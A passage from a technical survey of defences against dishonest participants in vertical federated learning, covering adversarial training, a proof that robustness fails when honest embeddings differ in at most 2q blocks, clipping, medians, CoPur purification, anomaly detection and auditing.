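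| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Low confidence on perturbed noise | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |

On MNIST, the high-confidence region moved so far away that it may not matter in practice. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the factor rose but less than doubled, and on CIFAR-100 it didn't change. The training aimed at low confidence rather than correct predictions, so these results are indirect evidence about heads that receive false blocks. Still, they show that PGD training can move the high-confidence region outwards by very different amounts on different datasets, and that engineers can't assume the problem has gone away.

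After the special training, the problem was much smaller inside the normal pixel range. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to values between 0 and 1, the ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. For the specially trained networks, the share was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100, 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.2% on SVHN.

Changing the architecture can have a stronger effect. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points. A head of this type would stop an agent from dictating the answer by sending enormous values. But if each function takes the whole stacked embedding as input, one extreme block moves the embedding far from every centre. The agent could then stop the honest agents' evidence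 from affecting the prediction, which is also a successful attack.

### Arbitrary messages within a fixed range

Adversarial training does better when an agent may send anything within a fixed range. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which each agent has its own complete classifier and sends the server a list of class probabilities. The entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so no two possible messages are far apart. A dishonest agent can send any such list, even one that puts all the probability on a wrong class.

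For each training sample, the server picks up to f agents at random and replaces their messages. It runs PGD on unrestricted numbers and passes them through softmax, so each false message is a valid list of probabilities. It repeats this for several groups of agents to approximate the worst loss, then trains a network that combines the messages. The network averages a learned representation of each message and predicts from the average, so the order of the agents doesn't affect the prediction.

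Dhasade and colleagues tested 17 agents, four of them dishonest, and recorded the lowest accuracy across five attacks. Adversarial training raised it from 47.4% to 65.1% on CIFAR-100. The gains on CIFAR-10 and a news classification task were 2.6 and 0.3 points, both smaller than the variation between runs. Giving PGD more steps in the test than in training didn't reduce accuracy in experiments that combined adversarial training with a trimmed average of the messages. One would expect this if the training attack had already covered most of the range.

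Liu and colleagues doubt that any network could learn to undo every combination of false blocks at every size. Yet Dhasade and colleagues found that training on a small sample of the possible groups of attackers was enough, even though there are 2,380 ways to choose four attackers from 17 agents. It helps a great deal that their agents are interchangeable. In VFL, a false audio embedding and a false location embedding have different effects, so the head must learn to handle each one separately.

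These systems also have more redundancy than most VFL systems, since every agent sees the whole sample and can predict the label alone. A fixed range removes the problem of distant regions, but it can't replace information that only the compromised agent had.

### A limit on every defence

Even a perfect head can't always recover from arbitrary messages. Suppose an attacker can replace up to q blocks and the server doesn't know which ones. If two honest embeddings have different labels and differ in at most 2q blocks, no rule can classify both correctly under every such attack.

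To prove this, let h and h′ be the two embeddings, and split the blocks where they differ into two groups, D_1 and D_2, with at most q blocks in each. Let m be the message that takes the blocks in D_1 from h′, the blocks in D_2 from h, and the remaining blocks from either, since they are the same in both.

The server could receive the same message m if the honest embedding is h and an attacker replaced the blocks in D_1, or if the honest embedding is h′ and an attacker replaced the blocks in D_2. Each attacker changes at most q blocks. A deterministic rule must give the same answer in both cases, but their labels differ, so it is wrong in at least one. A randomized rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the cases.

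With q = 1 and three agents, two samples might have the embeddings (a, b, c) and (a′, b′, c). If the server receives (a′, b, c), either the sample is the first and agent 1 altered its part, or the sample is the second and agent 2 altered its part. No amount of training can enable the server to distinguish these cases.

The converse also holds. If every two honest embeddings with different labels differ in more than 2q blocks, some rule gives the correct label despite any q false blocks. When the server receives m, it finds an honest embedding that differs from m in at most q blocks and outputs that embedding's label. The true embedding h is one such embedding. If the server finds another, h″, then h and h″ each differ from m in at most q blocks, so they differ from each other in at most 2q. By assumption they have the same label, so the output is correct.

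Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, with valid messages far enough apart that a few errors can't turn one into another. The rule in the proof is meant to show that 2q is the exact boundary, and it isn't practical because it needs a complete list of possible honest embeddings and their labels. The proofs behind CoPur count blocks in a similar way, but they are about recovering the whole honest embedding, which requires stronger conditions than recovering only the label.

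Having more honest agents than dishonest ones doesn't guarantee that the correct label can be recovered. Suppose three agents each send "yes" or "no", and the correct label is whatever the majority says when all are honest. The honest messages (yes, yes, no) and (yes, no, no) have different labels but differ in only one block, the second agent's answer, so an attacker who controls that agent can make them indistinguishable. If honest agents always agree, the only possible honest messages are (yes, yes, yes) and (no, no, no). These differ in all three blocks, so a majority vote tolerates one attacker.

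Complete agreement of this kind gives the most protection possible. A system of M agents that distinguishes at least two classes can tolerate q attackers on every sample only if M is greater than 2q. Four agents can therefore withstand at most one attacker, and ten can withstand at most four. Two agents can't withstand any, which generalizes the point by Qiu and colleagues about two parties whose features disagree.

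Half of this limit comes from not knowing which agents are attackers. If the server knew, it could discard their q blocks and would fail to distinguish only embeddings that match in all the remaining blocks. Even then, robust accuracy couldn't exceed the best accuracy achievable without those agents, because each attacker can send the same fixed block for every sample, which makes any head's output depend only on the other blocks.

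This puts the purpose of VFL in conflict with its security. A bank adds a retailer's data to get information that its own data lack. This information makes the difference for applicants who can have different labels even though their embeddings differ only in the retailer's block. For these applicants, the model can't correct for a dishonest retailer, so the retailer can remove any accuracy that only its data provide.

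The limit can leave some samples safe from attack. Suppose 20% of samples fall into pairs whose two members are equally likely, have different labels and differ in at most 2q blocks. At least one member of each pair is open to attack, so no defence can guarantee more than 90% accuracy. The real figure is hard to measure because two recorded embeddings almost never share a block exactly. The proof covers all the honest embeddings that could occur, so engineers would have to estimate from limited data which combinations of blocks are possible. A real attacker may also lack the knowledge of other agents' blocks needed to find the ambiguous message.

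The failures in the CoPur experiments were probably due more to training than to this limit. On the same targeted attacks, CoPur itself kept 83.7% accuracy on NUS-WIDE and 79.0% on ExtraSensory, so the honest agents' blocks must have contained enough information for most samples, and the heads didn't learn to use it through adversarial training.

Limiting the size of perturbations prevents the attacker from replacing a whole block with one from another sample. When each block can move by at most ε, two embeddings remain distinguishable if they are more than 2ε apart in even one block. Adversarial training could therefore work almost perfectly on Tu and colleagues' feature maps with three of four vehicles compromised, which would be impossible if those vehicles could send anything.

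## What to add when a compromised agent can send anything

A head trained with PGD fails on messages outside the region that training covered, so when a compromised agent can send anything, the server has to change more than the head's weights. It can restrict the values that reach the head, limit how far one agent can move the prediction, or use the honest agents' blocks to repair or reject a false block.

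### Restricting the values that reach the head

In a range check, the server records the smallest value a_j and the largest value b_j of each entry j over honest training embeddings. At prediction time, it moves any value outside that range to the nearer end. No message can then change entry j by more than b_j − a_j, so training only has to cover a bounded set, whatever an agent sends. The only change to PGD is to project h + δ into these ranges instead of keeping δ within ε.

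In the two-agent example, agent 1 contributes 1 to the score and agent 2 sends (1, 0.5) with weights (2, −1). Suppose the server limits every entry to the range 0 to 1. The worst block agent 2 can send is then (0, 1), which contributes −1 and brings the score to zero. If training halves agent 2's weights, its worst contribution is −0.5 and the score cannot fall below 0.5. Shrinking the weights can prevent the failure here because the range check stops agent 2 from sending larger values to compensate. This protects the sample in the example, but not every sample in a two-agent system.

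A range check does little without such training, since the attack by Yao and colleagues succeeds within the limits of a simple magnitude detector.

Norm clipping limits the length of a whole block. The server replaces h_i with

h_i · min(1, R/‖h_i‖₂),

which leaves blocks shorter than R alone and shrinks longer ones to length R. If agent 2 sends (−2000, 1000), the original head receives a contribution of −5,000. With R = 1.2, just above the honest block's length of 1.12, the message becomes (−1.07, 0.54) and contributes −2.68. That is far less damage, but it still flips the prediction.

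Normalisation divides every block by its own length, so all blocks have length 1. Agent 2's message then becomes (−0.89, 0.45) and contributes −2.24, again more than agent 1 can offset. The attacker no longer gains from size, but it can still choose any direction, and the direction determines which class the block supports. In feature flipping, the message −A · h_i normalises to the same block for every A, so increasing A doesn't help the attacker, but the reversed sign remains. When an honest block is short because its sensor detected almost nothing, normalisation enlarges both the block and its noise.

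Standardising each entry with a stored mean and standard deviation, as in the training loop, helps set ε but does not limit the values a compromised agent can send. A value a million standard deviations from the mean is still that far away after standardising.

Randomised smoothing has the opposite problem, since it tolerates only small changes. The server adds Gaussian noise to the embedding many times and takes a majority vote over the predictions. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two likeliest classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under it, no change shorter than

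(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 1 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, this length is 2.33. Clipping at R still lets an attacker move a block by 2R, and covering that would take σ = 0.86R. In a block of 64 entries, such noise is about seven times as long as the longest block the server accepts.

### Rounded and hashed embeddings

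Agents can also send whole numbers or bits. In *Integer Is Enough*, Qiu, Pu and colleagues (2024) had two agents round each embedding entry to the nearest integer, and passed gradients through the rounding unchanged during training. They compared this with binary embeddings, which earlier methods produced by hashing data into short strings of bits. With 16 numbers per agent on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 75.3% for ordinary embeddings, 75.7% for integers and 70.1% for bits.

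They then ran a targeted PGD attack on 100 samples, using full knowledge of the head and changing each entry by up to 2. Each cell gives the success rate with a step size of 0.1, then with a step size of 1.

| Embedding | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 100% | 86% / 82% | 98% / 95% |
| Binary | 0% / 100% | 0% / 94% | 0% / 64% |
| Integer | 0% / 96% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 43% |

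A step of 0.1 can't move an entry from one integer to the next, so the attack never changed the message and the zeros don't show that the defence works. Steps of 1 did change it. Even the 43% on CIFAR-10 makes the integer messages look more robust than they were, because only 9% of the samples kept their correct prediction. Most of the others went to wrong classes that the attacker hadn't chosen.

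Rounding values to integers also doesn't limit how large they can be, but fixing the number of bits does. An agent that sends 16 bits has only 65,536 possible messages, so the server can run the head on all of them and find the exact worst case for one compromised agent, which PGD can only estimate.

### Capping each agent's influence

A clipped vote generalises the earlier ReLU head whose score levels off. The head turns each block into a separate score s_i, positive for one class and negative for the other, clips it to the range from −c to c, and adds the scores. If all M agents contribute c, the total is Mc. A corrupted agent can replace c with −c, which takes away 2c, so q corrupted agents leave a margin of

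(M − 2q)c.

Ten agents can therefore tolerate three corrupted ones with 4c to spare. Four corrupted agents leave 2c and five leave nothing.

Honest agents rarely agree so completely. In general, no q agents can reverse a positive prediction if the total exceeds the sum of the q largest values of s_i + c. Suppose c = 1, seven agents contribute 0.8 and three contribute −0.2, for a total of 5. Corrupting two of the seven lowers the total by at most 3.6, so the prediction stays positive, but corrupting three can lower it by 5.4 and reverse the prediction. The server can apply the same test to the scores it receives, even if some are false. If the received total passes and at most q agents are compromised, the honest scores would have given the same prediction.

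However, a sum of separate scores can't represent evidence that depends on a combination of blocks. For example, high spending in a retailer's records may indicate risk only for customers whose bank records show a low income.

A median similarly limits each agent's influence when agents send comparable values. Tu and colleagues replaced the mean with a median when merging the vehicles' feature maps. With six vehicles and one attacker, average precision was 86.30 with the median and 76.18 with the mean. Without an attack, the median scored 90.75 and the mean 92.94, because a median discards more information. A softened median reduced that loss, scoring 92.49 without an attack and 84.99 under attack.

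With four vehicles, the median reached 67.70 under attack, while the model trained against one attacker reached 90.00. These attacks changed each feature by at most 0.1, which favours adversarial training. If most of the values at a position are honest, the median of all the values lies between the smallest and largest honest ones, however extreme the false ones are. PGD training gives no such guarantee. But when only one vehicle sees an object, its honest features are also outliers, and the median may remove them.

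VFL embeddings aren't comparable entry by entry, so the server would have to take the median of the agents' class scores rather than of their embeddings. Dhasade and colleagues similarly adapt robust averages from horizontal federated learning to class probabilities.

Randomised ablation works for agents with different kinds of data. The server trains the head on randomly chosen groups of K agents, setting the other blocks to zero, and predicts by a majority vote over many such groups. A compromised agent can affect only the votes of groups that include it. With ten agents and K = 4, each agent is in 40% of the groups, so one attacker can change at most 40% of the votes. In a two-class task, a correct prediction is guaranteed to stay correct only if more than 90% of all votes would be correct without the attack. A smaller K lets an attacker change fewer votes but leaves each group with less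 information.

### Repairing false blocks

CoPur uses the overlap between agents' information to estimate what a compromised agent should have sent. Before deployment, the server trains an autoencoder on honest embeddings, and then trains the head on the autoencoder's outputs. At prediction time, Liu and colleagues look for a plausible honest embedding l that differs from the received h in as few blocks as possible. Counting differing blocks makes the problem too hard to solve exactly, so they minimise the total length of the differences:

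min over l of Σ_i ‖[h − l]_i‖₂, subject to Σ_i ‖[AE(l) − l]_i‖₂ ≤ δ.

Here [·]_i is agent i's block and AE(l) is the autoencoder's output for l. The constraint keeps l close to embeddings that the autoencoder can reproduce. The first sum, known as an ℓ2,1 norm, covers only the agents that sent a block, so the method also handles missing blocks. The head then predicts from the autoencoder's output for the best l. According to *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, each test sample takes a few seconds to process, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

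Suppose five agents each send one number, and all honest agents send the same number. The server receives (1, 1, 1, 1, 101). Every plausible embedding repeats some number a five times, and the sum of absolute distances, 4|1 − a| + |101 − a|, is smallest at a = 1, the honest value. Minimising squared distances would instead give the average, 21, and a larger false value would move it further from 1.

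Manifold projection, an older defence, passes the received embedding through the autoencoder once and gives the output to the head. If the plausible embeddings form a flat subspace, projecting h = l + e onto it leaves an error equal to the projection of e, which grows with the attack.

CoPur recovers the honest embedding exactly if the autoencoder reproduces it exactly and the blocks overlap enough. Let v be the difference between any two of the autoencoder's possible outputs, and let B be any set of q blocks. The condition is

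Σ_(i not in B) ‖v_i‖₂ > Σ_(i in B) ‖v_i‖₂.

Under this condition, any q blocks must hold less than half of the difference between two plausible embeddings. To see why this is enough, let B be the corrupted blocks and compare the honest embedding with another plausible one that differs from it by v. Choosing the other embedding increases the objective by Σ_{i∉B}‖v_i‖ over the honest blocks and, by the triangle inequality, decreases it by at most Σ_{i∈B}‖v_i‖ over the corrupted blocks. The increase is larger, so the honest embedding has the lower objective value, however large the false message is.

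This condition is stricter than the 2q-block limit that applies to every defence. If the five blocks of v have lengths 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the two embeddings differ in all five, but an attacker who controls the first block can still mislead the search. When the autoencoder is accurate only to within δ, a stronger version of the condition keeps the error in the recovered embedding below a bound Δ.

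Liu and colleagues call the method certifiably robust, but the certificate depends on a condition that they couldn't calculate for real data. In the supplement, they calculate it only for extreme cases, such as agents with identical embeddings. The evidence for practical use is therefore the measured accuracy, shown here with one compromised agent.

| Defence | NUS-WIDE, targeted | ExtraSensory, targeted | NUS-WIDE, flipping | ExtraSensory, flipping |
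|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% ± 0.3 | 40.4% ± 16.9 | 68.4% ± 17.5 | 69.6% ± 8.8 |
| Randomised smoothing | 41.8% ± 6.3 | 42.4% ± 17.9 | 68.8% ± 16.9 | 70.4% ± 8.0 |
| Randomised ablation | 65.3% ± 5.3 | 59.6% ± 27.5 | 77.2% ± 2.1 | 69.7% ± 12.0 |
| Manifold projection | 81.3% ± 1.2 | 53.6% ± 35.7 | 64.3% ± 11.1 | 75.0% ± 4.4 |
| CoPur | 83.7% ± 0.9 | 79.0% ± 5.0 | 82.1% ± 0.7 | 82.6% ± 2.7 |

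CoPur has the highest average in every column, and its results vary little. It leads manifold projection by only 2.4 points against the targeted attack on NUS-WIDE, but projection's results varied widely on ExtraSensory, and it may have done harm against feature flipping on NUS-WIDE. CoPur's clean accuracy on ExtraSensory was 85.7%, slightly above the undefended system's 83.5%.

CoPur's repair gets worse when it has less honest information to work from. When the first NUS-WIDE agent sent nothing during the targeted attack, accuracy fell to 71.8%. On ExtraSensory, accuracy stayed very high when three of the ten agents flipped their embeddings, but dropped clearly when four did. Those four held audio, phone state, surroundings and time of day. The phone's accelerometer is more useful than its state for detecting sitting, so a different four might have done more damage.

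*RVFR*, an earlier method by the same group (Liu, Xie and colleagues), also repairs the training data. The server trains each agent's extractor separately, fits an autoencoder that tolerates a small share of poisoned samples, purifies the stored embeddings and trains the head on them. On NUS-WIDE, this cut a backdoor's success rate from 49.3% to 3.6% with four agents and from 99.3% to 9.5% with two. The proof requires an honest majority, so it doesn't cover the two-agent result. RVFR also purifies embeddings at prediction time, but the experiments tested only backdoors.

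### Whether the attacks targeted the purifier

Liu and colleagues define the PGD attack using the gradient of the head's loss, and that gradient doesn't pass through the purification. Feature flipping uses no gradient. The 83.7% and 79.0% are therefore upper limits, and an adaptive attack might produce lower figures. If CoPur's condition held, no attack could get past the purification, but nobody has confirmed that it holds on these datasets.

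An attacker who knew about the purification would target its output. It could differentiate through the search steps, or copy its block from a target-class embedding that resembles what the honest agents are sending, so that the search can easily reach that embedding.

In *RIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the copying approach. The attack, LR-BA, starts from the average embedding of the target class and adjusts it until a stand-in model predicts that class. CoPur was vulnerable to it in most of their scenarios, which included images, credit records and bank marketing data. They explain that the optimised embeddings may lie among the plausible ones, where purification has little to correct.

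Yao and colleagues' attack also adapts to some extent, since it estimates gradients from the system's outputs. On Fashion-MNIST with a small perturbation limit, manifold projection cut the attack's untargeted success by between 35% and 72%, while smoothing barely reduced it. Projection was the best of the defences they tried, but it didn't stop every attack.

### Detecting false blocks

Cho and colleagues' defence predicts each agent's block from the others with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. If the prediction error is large, the server treats the block as false and replaces it with the predicted one. This requires most agents to be honest. Against single attackers, the defence raised robust accuracy by an average factor of 18 compared with no defence. A factor this large can reflect a starting point near zero, since a rise from 4% to 72%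 would produce it. Neither attack in the comparison, LR-BA or feature flipping, is adapted to the new detector.

The method adapts VFLIP, a defence against backdoors. *HASSLE* (2025) reports that VFLIP performed inconsistently on NUS-WIDE and on ImageNette, a small photograph collection. The paper's attack starts during training and produces embeddings that look ordinary. Even in the first round, when they deviate most, their highest anomaly scores were less than one standard deviation above the population's average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold low enough to catch them all would reject at least 16% of honest embeddings. The detector-aware attack by Tan and colleagues also evades detectors at prediction time.

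Detection has worked better against backdoors when most training samples are clean. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compresses the combined embeddings to two dimensions, expands them again to magnify small differences, and keeps the samples near the median. On CIFAR-10, with one of four agents malicious and 1% of embeddings poisoned, this cut one backdoor's success rate from 76% to 6%, compared with 17% for VFLIP and 57% for a trimmed mean. An attack that Dou and colleagues designed against their own filter succeeded 8% of the time, or 14% with three of eight agents malicious. At prediction time, though, a compromised agent can falsify every sample, so the median is computed from false embeddings.

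Auditing avoids having to judge whether an embedding looks normal. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) proposes checking a sample of an agent's computations, and reports a 100% detection rate in high-volume systems. The volume matters because a small sample can miss rare tampering. If an agent tampers with 5% of predictions, 100 random checks have a 99.4% chance of including at least one tampered prediction. If it tampers with one in a thousand, the chance is under 10%, so an agent that wants a single fraudulent loan would probably escape detection.

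### Adversarial training on top of each remedy

There is little direct evidence on whether adversarial training improves these defences.

| Remedy | What training should attack | Measured effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Range checks and clipping | Every message within the limits | Dhasade and colleagues gained 17.7 points on CIFAR-100 with class probabilities, and little on two other tasks |
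| Rounding and hashing | Other valid codes | None in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues |
| Clipped vote | The q most damaging changes of score | None in the works discussed here |
| Median | Blocks of up to q agents, through the median | Tu and colleagues tested the two separately |
| Randomised ablation | Groups that include a false block | None in the CoPur experiments |
| Purification | The purified embedding, within Δ | None in the CoPur experiments |
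| Detection | Messages that the detector accepts | Poibrenski and colleagues found a gain for vehicles with an agreement check |

If the server sums clipped votes and each agent can reach both ends of its range, the server can compute the worst case without PGD. Suppose each vote s_i is clipped to [−c, c] and q agents are compromised. For a positive sample, the worst case is the total minus the q largest values of s_i + c, and the server can train on that result directly.

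Purification and adversarial training may work well together. When CoPur's condition holds, purification reduces an unlimited perturbation to an error of at most Δ, and PGD training can handle bounded errors. The server could estimate Δ by attacking training samples and measuring the distance between the purified and honest embeddings. The gain may be small, because smoothing the head targets the same remaining error and usually changed CoPur's robust accuracy by less than 1%. But that result comes from attacks that ignored the purifier, and a stronger attack could leave a larger error for the head to tolerate.

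With a detector, training should look for messages that do damage and still pass. If φ is the anomaly score and τ the threshold for rejection, PGD can maximise

L(g(h + m ⊙ δ; θ), y) − λ · max(0, φ(h + m ⊙ δ) − τ),

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the threshold. The server should discard any result that the detector would still reject, since the head will never receive it. Poibrenski and colleagues' gain came from perturbations of limited size, so the effect of this kind of training on an agent that may send anything the detector accepts is still unknown.
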